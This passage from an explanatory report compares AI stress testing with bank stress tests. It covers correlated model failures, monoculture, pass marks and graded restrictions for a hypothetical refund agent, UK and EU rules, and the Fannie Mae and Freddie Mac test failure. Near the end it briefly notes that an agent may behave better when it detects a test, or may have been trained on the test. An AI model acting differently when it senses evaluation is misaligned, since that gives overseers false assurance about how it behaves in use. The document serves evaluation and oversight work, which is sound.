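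The separate tests miss this because the systems share both a cause of failure and a safeguard. Failures are correlated if they tend to happen together because of a shared cause. Banks have the same problem with loans, and two economists at Germany's central bank have measured how large the effect can be.

### A car-industry downturn at 28 German banks

Duellmann and Erdelmeier (2009), in *Crash Testing German Banks*, estimated what a downturn in the car industry would do to 28 banks that held almost 60% of German banking assets. Each bank had less than 2% of its company loans in the car industry, yet expected losses on all company loans rose by 70% to 80% at nearly every bank. The average expected loss rose from 0.44% to 0.77% of the amount lent. When the researchers applied the downturn to the car loans alone, expected losses rose by less than 2.5%.

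Their model gives each borrower a number Y, which represents the change in the value of its assets over a year:

Y = r × X + √(1 − r²) × ε

X is the state of the borrower's industry, and ε is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight r, set at 0.373, determines how much the industry matters. A borrower defaults if Y falls below a threshold, which the researchers chose to match the industry's past insolvency rate.

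The industries are linked because their X values tend to rise and fall together. The researchers estimated the correlations from two years of share prices, which gave 0.73 between the car industry and industrial goods and 0.46 between the car industry and health care.

The scenario was a 10% average fall in car production, which matches the average of the worst third of yearly changes from 1996 to 2007. The stress test therefore used only the simulated years in which the car industry's X was in its worst third, and the correlations between industries carried the effect to the others. In the model, a car company's chance of default then rises from 1.1% to about 2.4%, and an industrial-goods company's from 1.2% to about 2.2%. Industrial goods and financial services together made up about 60% of the lending, so they contributed far more to the extra losses than the car companies did.

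Duellmann and Erdelmeier had no default probabilities for individual borrowers, so they used industry averages, which they consider one of the study's most severe limitations. A bank that lends only to the soundest car suppliers gets the same default rate in the model as one that lends to the weakest. The results also depend on the correlations. With estimates from 1997 and 1998, when the car industry's links to other industries were stronger, expected losses rose by 78% to 93%.

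The researchers warn against reading these statistical links as cause and effect. Bad years for car makers are often bad for the whole economy, so the scenario includes many general recessions. If stricter emissions rules hurt car makers alone, losses elsewhere would probably rise by much less than the study suggests.

### The one-factor formula

The model becomes simpler if all borrowers depend on a single shared factor. The probability that a borrower defaults, given the state of that factor, is then

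p(z) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × z) / √(1 − ρ) )

- p is the ordinary probability of default, averaged over good and bad states.
- z is the state of the shared factor, such as the economy. It is 0 in a typical state and negative in a bad one. A one-in-a-hundred bad state has z = −2.33.
- ρ is the correlation between the Y values of any two borrowers, equal to r² in the German model when both are in the same industry.
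- Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which does the reverse.
- p(z) is the probability of default in state z.

Take a borrower with an ordinary default probability of 1%, for which Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33. In a one-in-a-hundred bad state with a correlation of 0.2,

p(z) = Φ( (−2.33 + 0.447 × 2.33) / 0.894 ) = Φ(−1.44) ≈ 7.5%

With a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 17%.

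| Correlation ρ | Default probability in a typical state | In a one-in-a-hundred bad state | Chance that two given borrowers both default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 7.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 17% | 0.13% |

The long-run average default rate is 1% in every row. Correlation shifts defaults from typical years to bad ones, so someone who observes only typical years will underestimate the average. With a correlation of 0.5, their estimate would be about 20 times too low.

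### From borrowers to AI systems

For AI systems, the shared factor could be a common base model, a common supplier, or an attack that works on many systems. Suppose 100 shops use the same refund agent, and each shop's agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in a month is less than one in ten million. With a correlation of 0.2, a one-in-a-hundred bad month has seven or eight failures on average, and with a correlation of 0.5, about 17. A shop that tests only its own agent can't tell these cases apart, because its failure rate is 1% in all of them.

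Extending this from loans to AI is speculative. The German researchers could estimate correlations between industries from share prices, but AI has too little loss history for a comparable estimate. It is also less clear what Y would be for AI. A company's asset value can fall towards a threshold, but a refund agent may have no measurable quantity that declines before it fails.

The formula also assumes that a slightly worse month brings slightly more failures, but a supplier outage can make every agent fail at once. Suppose that the supplier goes down in one month out of 1,000 and all 100 agents fail, and that in other months each agent fails independently with a probability of 0.9%. Each agent still fails in about 1% of months. An analyst who fitted the formula to how often pairs of agents fail together would get a correlation of about 0.45 and would expect 37 failures in a one-in-1,000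 month instead of 100.

Attacks don't happen by chance, so counting failures seems better than using the formula. When a tester finds a trick that works on one agent, they can try it on all the others and record how many also fail.

### How often language models fail together

Different language models make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did pairs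 of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option may be much more tempting than the rest. To allow for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes each pair of models, uses all the other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, and measures how far the pair exceeds that level. When a company's two systems fail together, switching one to a different model may help if the models share a weakness, but not if the input would mislead almost any model.

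Correlated errors also reduce the value of asking several models. If N estimates are equally accurate and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average is as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. At that level, 30 estimates are worth only 1.65 independent ones, and no number of further models would bring the total above 1.7.

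The correlation was even higher for forecasts of real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those figures come from earlier work, and some correlation is unavoidable when an event surprises everyone.

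Majority voting can fail when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

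Chen (2026) tested the one-factor formula in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote or other method that picks one of the models' answers could score above 94.8%. The one-factor formula, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of problems. A more detailed version with a separate correlation for every pair predicted 2.3%.

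The formula worked for two models, and the gap grew as Chen added more. A switch-like shared cause, such as the supplier's outage, would produce this pattern. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports that a model of the same general kind as the formula captures real errors well. The two findings may be compatible if the formula's errors become serious only in large groups.

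It is easy to use the wrong correlation in the formula, which can make the gap look much larger. The formula's ρ is the correlation between the hidden Y values, which is higher than the correlation between the visible results. For systems that each fail 1% of the time, a hidden correlation of 0.2 produces a correlation of only about 0.02 between failures. In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen used the visible correlation (0.53) instead of the hidden one (0.78). The formula then predicted joint failure on 0.16% of problems, and the real rate appeared to be 32 times the prediction instead of 2.5 times.

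Even the corrected gap is based on 17 problems, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 3.4 times. Some of the 17 may also reflect faults in the test. A program graded the answers by matching them to a key, and a wrong answer in the key would count as a failure by all 67 models. The best model scored only 83.6%, which is low for a benchmark that Chen elsewhere treats as nearly solved.

Multiple-choice tests can also understate joint failure, because with many models and only a few options, some model will often guess correctly. When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without the options, every model failed on ten of them. The refund agent writes its own replies and chooses its own actions, which is closer to the version without options.

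On 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the error scores of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12, while those of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. Buying models from different companies therefore does not guarantee that their errors will be independent, but the errors of some combinations may be nearly independent on some tasks.

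In software, combining models has brought real but limited gains. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes one study in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if failures had been independent.

Nearly all of these measurements come from models answering questions under ordinary conditions, and complete systems with different tools and instructions may fail together at a different rate. A company can measure the overlap by running its systems on the same inputs and recording the result for each item. Suppose the invoice reader gets 25 of 1,000 invoices wrong, and the company adds a second AI system to check the reader's entries. In a test with made-up errors, the checker misses 10%, which suggests that two or three wrong entries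 per 1,000 invoices will get through. But if the checker uses the same base model and misreads the same handwriting, it might miss 15 of the reader's 25 actual errors. The company should therefore test the checker on the reader's real mistakes.

### When many firms rely on one model

A company can choose two different models for itself, but it can't stop its competitors from choosing the same one. Researchers call this shared reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. The central theoretical result is from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021). As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises it, everyone together can be worse off when many firms adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each firm used before.

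When two firms hire in turn from the same applicants using the same ranking, the second firm has to take that ranking's second choice. With its own ranking, it could often hire its own first choice, who may be better because the choice reflects a separate judgment. Each firm still gains by switching to the more accurate shared algorithm, so neither has a reason to keep its own ranking.

Simulations with real résumés give mixed results. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the twentieth power) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, where each firm had one job to fill, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models. Those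 models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants miss out whether firms use one algorithm or many. They also describe the loss found in the 2021 paper, which Raghavan co-wrote, as modest and limited to particular conditions. The point about jobs doesn't apply to the refund agent's failures, because the number of wrong refunds isn't fixed.

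They also argue that using a single algorithm may make it easier to trace a bad outcome to its source and remove the cause, and this argument does carry over. People made a similar point about computer security when most of the world ran Windows. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) notes that programmers can start writing a patch while a computer worm is still spreading, whereas a blight destroys a potato crop. If a supplier corrects the refund agent's handling of lost confirmations, all 100 shops get the correction, but 100 teams would have to find the problem if each shop had its own agent.

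Diversity also requires money and skill. Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) argues that one operating system set up by experts is far safer than two set up by people with less expertise. For AI agents, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that using different models takes resources and gives up benefits of standardisation, such as easier maintenance. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, favour a compromise in which everyone runs the same software but a program automatically varies the copies, so that one attack is less likely to work on all of them.

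According to a column in Communications of the ACM, diversity makes a system more reliable only if the system can keep working after one part fails. Suppose each AI supplier is down on 1% of days, independently of the others, and the invoice company runs two systems. If both systems use the same supplier, both are down on 1% of days. If they use different suppliers, both are down on only 0.01% of days, but at least one is down on 1.99%. The clerk can cover for one system but not for two, so the company is better off with two suppliers. If every payment needed both systems and nobody could cover for either, a second supplier would nearly double the days on which payments stop.

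A shared fix also carries risks, because a bad update reaches everyone as quickly as a good one. In Xu and Wu's comparisons of successive OpenAI models, every upgrade made performance reliably worse on some items. A shared model seems easiest to justify for faults that do little damage before somebody notices and corrects them, such as misreading decimal commas. It is harder to justify for outages and attacks that can reach every user within hours, where a company needs a backup that doesn't depend on the same supplier.

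### What UK authorities plan to test

The UK has taken some steps towards testing these shared risks in finance. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority must conduct AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks". It also accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach.

The phrase "AI stress test" can refer to three different exercises, and a good result on one says little about the others.

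| Object of the test | Question | UK example |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Do AI agents behave badly, alone or together, under given conditions? | Simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets |
| Firms that use AI or face attacks with it | Can a bank keep its services running? | The operational exercise planned for 2027 |
| Investments in AI | Can the financial system absorb a fall in AI share prices? | The current exercise on private markets |

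In April, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied to the committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Breeden rejected the "wait and see" charge and agreed that stress testing is valuable, but did not commit to a separate AI stress test. Instead, the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its existing cyber and operational tests and studying how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy. Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that this could change quickly.

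The Bank is also working with other countries' authorities on simulations of AI trading agents, to learn when the agents would herd, for example by all selling at once, and so worsen a market fall. This is the closest of the UK plans to a stress test of AI systems. It needs a simulation because one agent's sale lowers the price that the next agent reacts to. The one-factor formula leaves out this effect, since its borrowers share a cause but don't influence one another. According to Breeden, the work could also explore how to design the agents' objectives to take account of public policy.

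The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page describes a voluntary, exploratory exercise that tests the most important financial firms. The 2026 round, which began in April, covers a disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers, and the Bank will publish general findings in summer 2027. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank confirmed in November that the 2027 exercise will include a scenario with frontier AI (the most capable models). It will examine how firms, and the sector as a whole, respond to disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the two regulators, 88% of the financial firms that responded expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

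These exercises come closest to a portfolio-level test, because many firms face the same scenario at once. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warns that common technologies and providers are making firms more interconnected. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once, just as an attack or a fault could.

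The tests of AI investments are about prices. In July, the Bank of England warned that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce UK GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). The Bank's current exercise on private markets, due to finish in 2027, already includes a fall in AI valuations as part of a global recession. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the next such exercise might cover turmoil caused by AI, but that the Bank had not decided. A collapse in AI shares and the failure of a widely used model could each happen without the other.

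None of these plans includes a test of the shared supplier itself. The Treasury Committee also asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee the services they provide to financial firms. When Breeden replied in April, the Treasury was still gathering the evidence it needed to decide.

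## Setting a pass mark and acting on the result

Someone has to decide what result is good enough before a test result can be used to choose a system. Suppose the online shop is choosing between two refund agents, A and B, for its 100,000 conversations a month. About 2% of these involve adverse conditions, such as an order tool that returns the wrong customer's record. A handles 95% of all conversations correctly and B handles 92%. But under adverse conditions, A fails severely once in 200 conversations, by giving the caller other customers' personal details, while B does so once in 5,000.

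The shop could require a minimum average accuracy. It could set a limit on expected harm, which is the rate of failure times its severity and the exposure. Or it could set a hard limit on severe failures, however good the other results are. With plausible thresholds, the rules disagree:

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of at least 94% | Passes (95%) | Fails (92%) |
| Expected cost of at most $200,000 a month | Fails ($550,000) | Passes ($100,000) |
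| At most one severe failure per 1,000 stressed conversations | Fails (5) | Passes (0.2) |

### Average accuracy and expected harm

A minimum average is the easiest rule to apply, because it doesn't require estimating how bad a failure would be, and a few hundred test conversations give a usable figure. But severe failures hardly affect the average. They occur in about ten of A's conversations a month, or 0.01%, so an update that eliminated them would raise its accuracy from 95% to 95.01%. An update that doubled them but also fixed a common spelling problem would probably raise the average.

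The limit on expected harm gives severe failures more weight. Suppose an ordinary error costs the shop $10 in staff time and a severe failure costs $50,000 in compensation, fines and lost customers. The monthly costs are then

A: 5,000 × $10 + 10 × $50,000 = $550,000

B: 8,000 × $10 + 0.4 × $50,000 = $100,000

By the same calculation, making A as safe as B under stress would save $480,000 a month, while making B as accurate as A would save $30,000.

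The drawback is that somebody has to choose the costs, and the ranking depends on them.

| Cost of an ordinary error | Cost of a severe failure | A per month | B per month | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,000 | $60,000 | $80,400 | A |
| $10 | $3,125 | $81,250 | $81,250 | Equal |
| $10 | $50,000 | $550,000 | $100,000 | B |
| $10 | $1,000,000 | $10,050,000 | $480,000 | B |
| $200 | $50,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,620,000 | A |

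B makes 3,000 more ordinary errors a month than A but 9.6 fewer severe ones, so B is cheaper whenever a severe failure costs more than about 312 times as much as an ordinary error. The shop may not know whether a leak costs $30,000 or $80,000, but it can probably tell that the cost is well above the break-even point of $3,125. At the original costs, A becomes cheaper only if stressed conversations make up less than 0.125% of all conversations, compared with the assumed 2%.

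Choosing between A and B can also take less evidence than accurately estimating B's failure rate. If A's failure rate is already known, about 640 stressed conversations with B without a severe failure would be enough, by the 3/n rule, to conclude that B is cheaper. Showing that B's rate is no higher than one in 5,000 would take 15,000 such conversations.

### Why severe failures need their own limit

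The $50,000 is itself an average, and averages of severe losses are hard to estimate. Suppose 99 of every 100 severe failures expose one customer's details and cost $10,000 each, while the remaining one exposes the whole customer list and costs $4 million. The average is about $50,000. But a shop that has recorded 20 severe failures has an 82% chance of never having seen a $4 million one, in which case it would estimate the average at $10,000.

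Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if very large values become rarer only slowly. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m / x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rarer. With α = 1.2, a loss ten times as large is only about 16 times as rare. A quarter of the average then comes from the one loss in 4,000 that is more than 1,000 times the smallest, so most samples of a few hundred failures would miss it. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and expected harm gives no usable number unless something caps the loss.

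Even a correct average can mislead a shop that couldn't survive the worst case. System A would make about 120 severe failures a year, with a 70% chance that at least one exposes the whole customer list. System B would make about five, with a 5% chance of that exposure. If a $4 million loss would bankrupt the shop, savings on ordinary errors in other months wouldn't prevent the bankruptcy.

A hard limit on severe failures removes the need to assign them a monetary value. It suits irreversible harms and harms to people who get none of the savings. It also suits deliberate attacks, because the attacker controls how many there are.

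At this volume, both agents would break a hard limit of no severe failures. Even B has about a one-in-three chance of a severe failure in any month. A shop that can't accept one has to remove the agent's access to personal details or not use an agent.

A rule that allows no severe failures during the test is workable, but its strictness depends on the length of the test.

| Stressed conversations in the test | Chance that A passes | Chance that B passes |
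|---|---|---|
| 200 | 37% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 82% |
| 5,000 | Almost zero | 37% |

A vendor could improve its chances of passing by running fewer conversations, so the shop should set the number of conversations along with the limit on severe failures. If it runs 1,000 and allows one severe failure, B passes 98% of the time and A passes 4% of the time. Even if an agent passes with one severe failure, the shop should still find out what caused it.

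The three rules can work together. A minimum average screens out agents that can't do the job, a limit on the severe failure rate removes the dangerous ones, and expected cost ranks the rest. The minimum average has to be low enough not to reject B before anyone looks at its severe failures.

### How US banks respond to a worse result

With a single pass mark, a system that just misses gets the same treatment as one that fails badly. US bank stress tests used to have a similar rule, under which the Federal Reserve could object once a year to a large bank's capital plan because of its stress-test results. The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) replaced that objection with the stress capital buffer, which requires a bank that does worse in the test to hold more capital.

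The Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement* sets out the calculation:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + planned dividends)

The capital ratio is the bank's common equity divided by its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The dividends cover four quarters and are measured as a percentage of the same weighted assets. For example, a bank's ratio might fall 3.4 points in the scenario, from 12% to 8.6%. Adding planned dividends of 0.6% gives a buffer of 4%, and adding the 4.5% minimum that applies to every bank gives a requirement of 8.5%. The requirement also includes a surcharge of at least 1% for the banks that matter most to the global financial system.

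Falling below the requirement has graded consequences too. The rules in eCFR's *Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge* limit how much a bank may pay out in dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. For the bank in the example, the limits would be:

| Capital ratio | Largest payout, as a share of eligible income |
|---|---|
| Above 8.5% | No limit |
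| Above 7.5%, up to 8.5% | 60% |
| Above 6.5%, up to 7.5% | 40% |
| Above 5.5%, up to 6.5% | 20% |
| 5.5% or less | None |

The 2020 rule defines eligible income as the past year's income minus payouts already made, or average quarterly income if that is larger. Without the second option, a bank that had already paid out all of the past year's income would have no eligible income, so the 60% limit at the first step would be as harsh as the last step.

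The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists 33 banks with buffers from 2.5% to 11.5%. The highest is for DB USA, Deutsche Bank's US company. Fourteen banks have the 2.5% minimum, two of them because no stress test has yet set their buffer. A better result would not lower the requirement for any of the 14, so the buffer varies with the result only for banks that do badly enough to need more than the minimum.

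New stress test results do not currently change any bank's capital buffer. In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected $708 billion in losses for 32 banks and a fall in their combined capital ratio from 12.8% to 11.2%. But it had voted in February to leave the buffers unchanged until 2027 so that the public could comment on its models first.

On 30 September the Federal Reserve adopted new stress test rules by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for public comment on scenarios and models every year. From 2028, it will average a bank's two latest results when it sets the buffer. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements with little effect on their overall level, according to the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência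 e responsabilidade* (TNOnline). Barr voted against the changes, arguing that they would significantly weaken the test.

Averaging makes planning easier for banks but delays the response to bad news. If a bank's projected fall goes from 2 points one year to 4 the next, the new rule counts it as 3. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) points out that averaging would make requirements slightly stricter if it applied today, because projected falls have shrunk from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026. If that trend reverses once averaging is in force, requirements will lag behind the growing risk.

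### Graded responses for an AI system

The shop can respond to a poor result by restricting what the AI agent does, since an agent has no capital ratio to adjust. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's and giving the agent no more authority than an untrusted account. The agent must not be able to waive these restrictions, so an order tool that can't open the customer list is a stronger safeguard than an instruction never to share it.

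**Narrower permissions** make failures less severe. If the agent can open only one customer's record at a time, it can't expose the whole list. In the example above, every severe failure would then cost $10,000, and A's monthly cost would fall from $550,000 to $150,000, even though A would make as many mistakes as before. The limit also rules out the $4 million loss, so the shop no longer has to estimate how often it occurs.

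**Human approval** reduces the rate of failure, but its value depends on knowing which conversations to check. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 90% of severe failures. If the shop can recognise the 2,000 stressed conversations, checking them costs $10,000 and brings A's total down to $110,000, even without narrower permissions. If it has to check all 100,000 because it can't recognise the stressed ones, the total is $600,000. The 90% is optimistic if staff get bored or have too many checks to do.

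**Lower volume**, at a tenth of the conversations, would cut A's severe failures from ten a month to about one. A's cost per conversation would stay the same, so this mainly limits the damage while the shop gathers evidence or waits for a fix.

The shop can arrange these responses in steps, as the bank rules do. One version uses the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe failures under stress:

| Upper bound | What the agent may do |
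|---|---|
| 0.1% or less | Handle all conversations, with staff reviewing a sample |
| Above 0.1%, up to 0.5% | Handle all conversations, but open only one record at a time |
| Above 0.5%, up to 1% | Handle a tenth of conversations, with staff approving any message that contains personal details |
| Above 1%, or not tested | Draft replies for staff to send |

If B completes 1,000 stressed conversations without a severe failure, the upper bound on its severe failure rate is 0.3%, and it can handle every conversation with limited access to records. If A fails severely five times in 1,000, its upper bound is about 1.05%, so it can only draft replies. Using the upper bound instead of the observed rate means that an agent with little testing starts under tight restrictions, which loosen as clean results accumulate. The percentages here are only illustrative. A shop should base its own on the losses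 it can bear and write them down before the test, so that they aren't influenced by anyone's preference for a particular agent.

Each restriction changes the system, so the shop also has to test the restricted version. An agent that can no longer open a second record might start guessing what is in it.

**Retesting** keeps the response up to date. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and to retest whatever the change affects. The Federal Reserve can similarly recalculate a bank's buffer after a material change in its business. The shop should not copy the two-year average, however, because results from before an update describe an agent it no longer uses. If an update raises an agent's severe failure rate from one in 5,000 to one in 200, averaging the old and new results gives only about half the current rate.

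### Disagreement over sufficient evidence

Financial firms already have to make these decisions. On 17 April 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, held a workshop with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. It brought together more than 30 senior people from banks such as Barclays, HSBC and Morgan Stanley, the insurer Aviva, and the regulators. Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* summarises the discussion and an anonymous poll.

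Participants rated stress tests and adversarial tests as more informative about how AI agents behave in use than benchmarks or trials in sandboxes (sealed-off test environments). The question left out live testing, so the poll doesn't show that they would prefer a stress test to a cautious trial with real customers. It also recorded participants' opinions, not how well each kind of test predicted failures, though many of them deploy or oversee such systems. Their view only partly fits OpenAI's forecasting results. A stress test can show how an agent fails and still be a poor way to forecast how often, and in OpenAI's results a set of deliberately hard prompts was a poor guide to whether failures would become more common in real traffic.

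Participants said financial firms, regulators and academics would disagree most about what counts as sufficient evidence. Goel's account of the discussions suggests why. Some participants said teams already have too many metrics and dashboards and too little clarity about which outcomes are acceptable. Firms also describe their risk tolerance differently. Some speak broadly of business impact, while other firms have low tolerance for certain risks, zero tolerance for others, and explicit limits that depend on a model's risk rating.

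A panel of current and former heads of model risk management said that the amount of testing should depend on the worst case for each use, and that in some settings "even 5% errors can be huge". They called for tests aimed at rare, extreme outcomes and for explicit thresholds on measures such as consistency and sensitivity to prompts. They considered benchmarks useful for checking minimum functionality, and a minimum average is best used for the same purpose in the shop's case. The panel also warned that business teams may bypass a slow testing process. This favors a short test with a clear consequence, even if a longer one would give a more precise rate.

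Participants discussed starting an AI system under tight restrictions and relaxing them as confidence grows. This makes the disagreement about evidence less of an obstacle, though it doesn't resolve it. A firm and its regulator can disagree about whether an agent is ready to act alone and still agree to let it draft replies. But they need to settle in advance which results would justify the next step, or they may end up deciding under business pressure.

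### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be robust, but it sets no numerical pass mark. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and relevant metrics in the instructions for use, and protect the system against attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs.

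The AI Act text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. A stress test with broken tools and confused users would be natural evidence of this resilience. But two providers could reasonably disagree about what is possible, and the article leaves common benchmarks and measurement methods to later work, which the Commission is to encourage. If providers declare accuracy as a plain average, A's 95% will look better than B's 92%.

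These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect a few days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products already covered by EU safety law. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes AI for employment, education and credit assessment, and the second includes AI in medical devices and machinery. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan therefore has until December 2027 to work out what "appropriate" means for its system. The shop's refund agent probably falls outside both groups, which leaves the shop to set its own pass mark.

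## How a stress test can mislead or do harm

A refund agent that meets the shop's pass mark can still fail badly in use. The test conditions may be out of date, the vendor may have trained the agent on the test, or the agent may behave better because it detects that the customers aren't real. A badly isolated test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it.

Bank supervisors have dealt with false assurance from stress tests for longer than AI developers have. The clearest example is a test that two American mortgage companies passed for six years.

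### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In mid-2008, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. From 2002, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), calculated every quarter how much capital each company would need to survive ten years of falling house prices and large changes in interest rates. When the test was new, prominent economists concluded that a company that met it had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. By their own reported figures, both companies had far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

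Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. In data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90% of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. At the end of 2007, even with the actual later house prices and interest rates as inputs, the old model forecast that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2%, and it rose to 2.5% in 2008.

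The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO copied the path of house prices in Texas and its neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, in which prices fell by 11% from peak to trough. In the crisis, prices fell by 18% across the country. The scenario had prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters, the period when new loans are most likely to default.

The table shows when different versions of the test would first have estimated losses above 0.45% of the loans, the minimum capital the law required for guarantees anyway.

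| Model | House prices fall 11%, as OFHEO assumed | House prices fall 18%, as they did |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted every quarter, with added variables such as credit scores | Near the end of 2007 | Second half of 2006 |

Either fix alone would have given about three more quarters of warning, and both together would have given about two more years. But nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall, so the last column depends on hindsight. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to foresee a fall larger than any on record. They point out that a scenario harsh enough to make failure impossible could cost more than the stability is worth. They are more critical of the assumption that prices would start by rising.

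Even the repaired test covered only loans the companies already had, but more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. As a result, it implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. OFHEO had considered including future loans, but it would have had to guess how many the companies would buy and how risky those loans would be.

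The shop's test can go out of date in the same ways. The test conversations may come from a year when the shop sold only clothes, and the shop may since have let the agent handle refunds on electronics. The old test gives little evidence of how well the agent does the new work, so the shop should retest before it expands the agent's job.

The shop can also compare the failures its test predicts with the failures that occur in use. OFHEO's model was predicting too few defaults well before 2006, when the errors were still small. Suppose the shop's test implies three failures in every 1,000 real conversations. If staff check 1,000 and find eight failures, the shop should retest, because eight or more would occur only about 1% of the time if the true rate were three in 1,000.

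### Publishing the test in advance

OFHEO never updated its model, partly because it had made the model public. The law required a test specific enough for anyone with the data to apply, and OFHEO printed every equation and parameter. Any real change would have required another round of public comment. Frame and colleagues argue that this turned the test into a compliance exercise and let the companies take on risks the model didn't capture.

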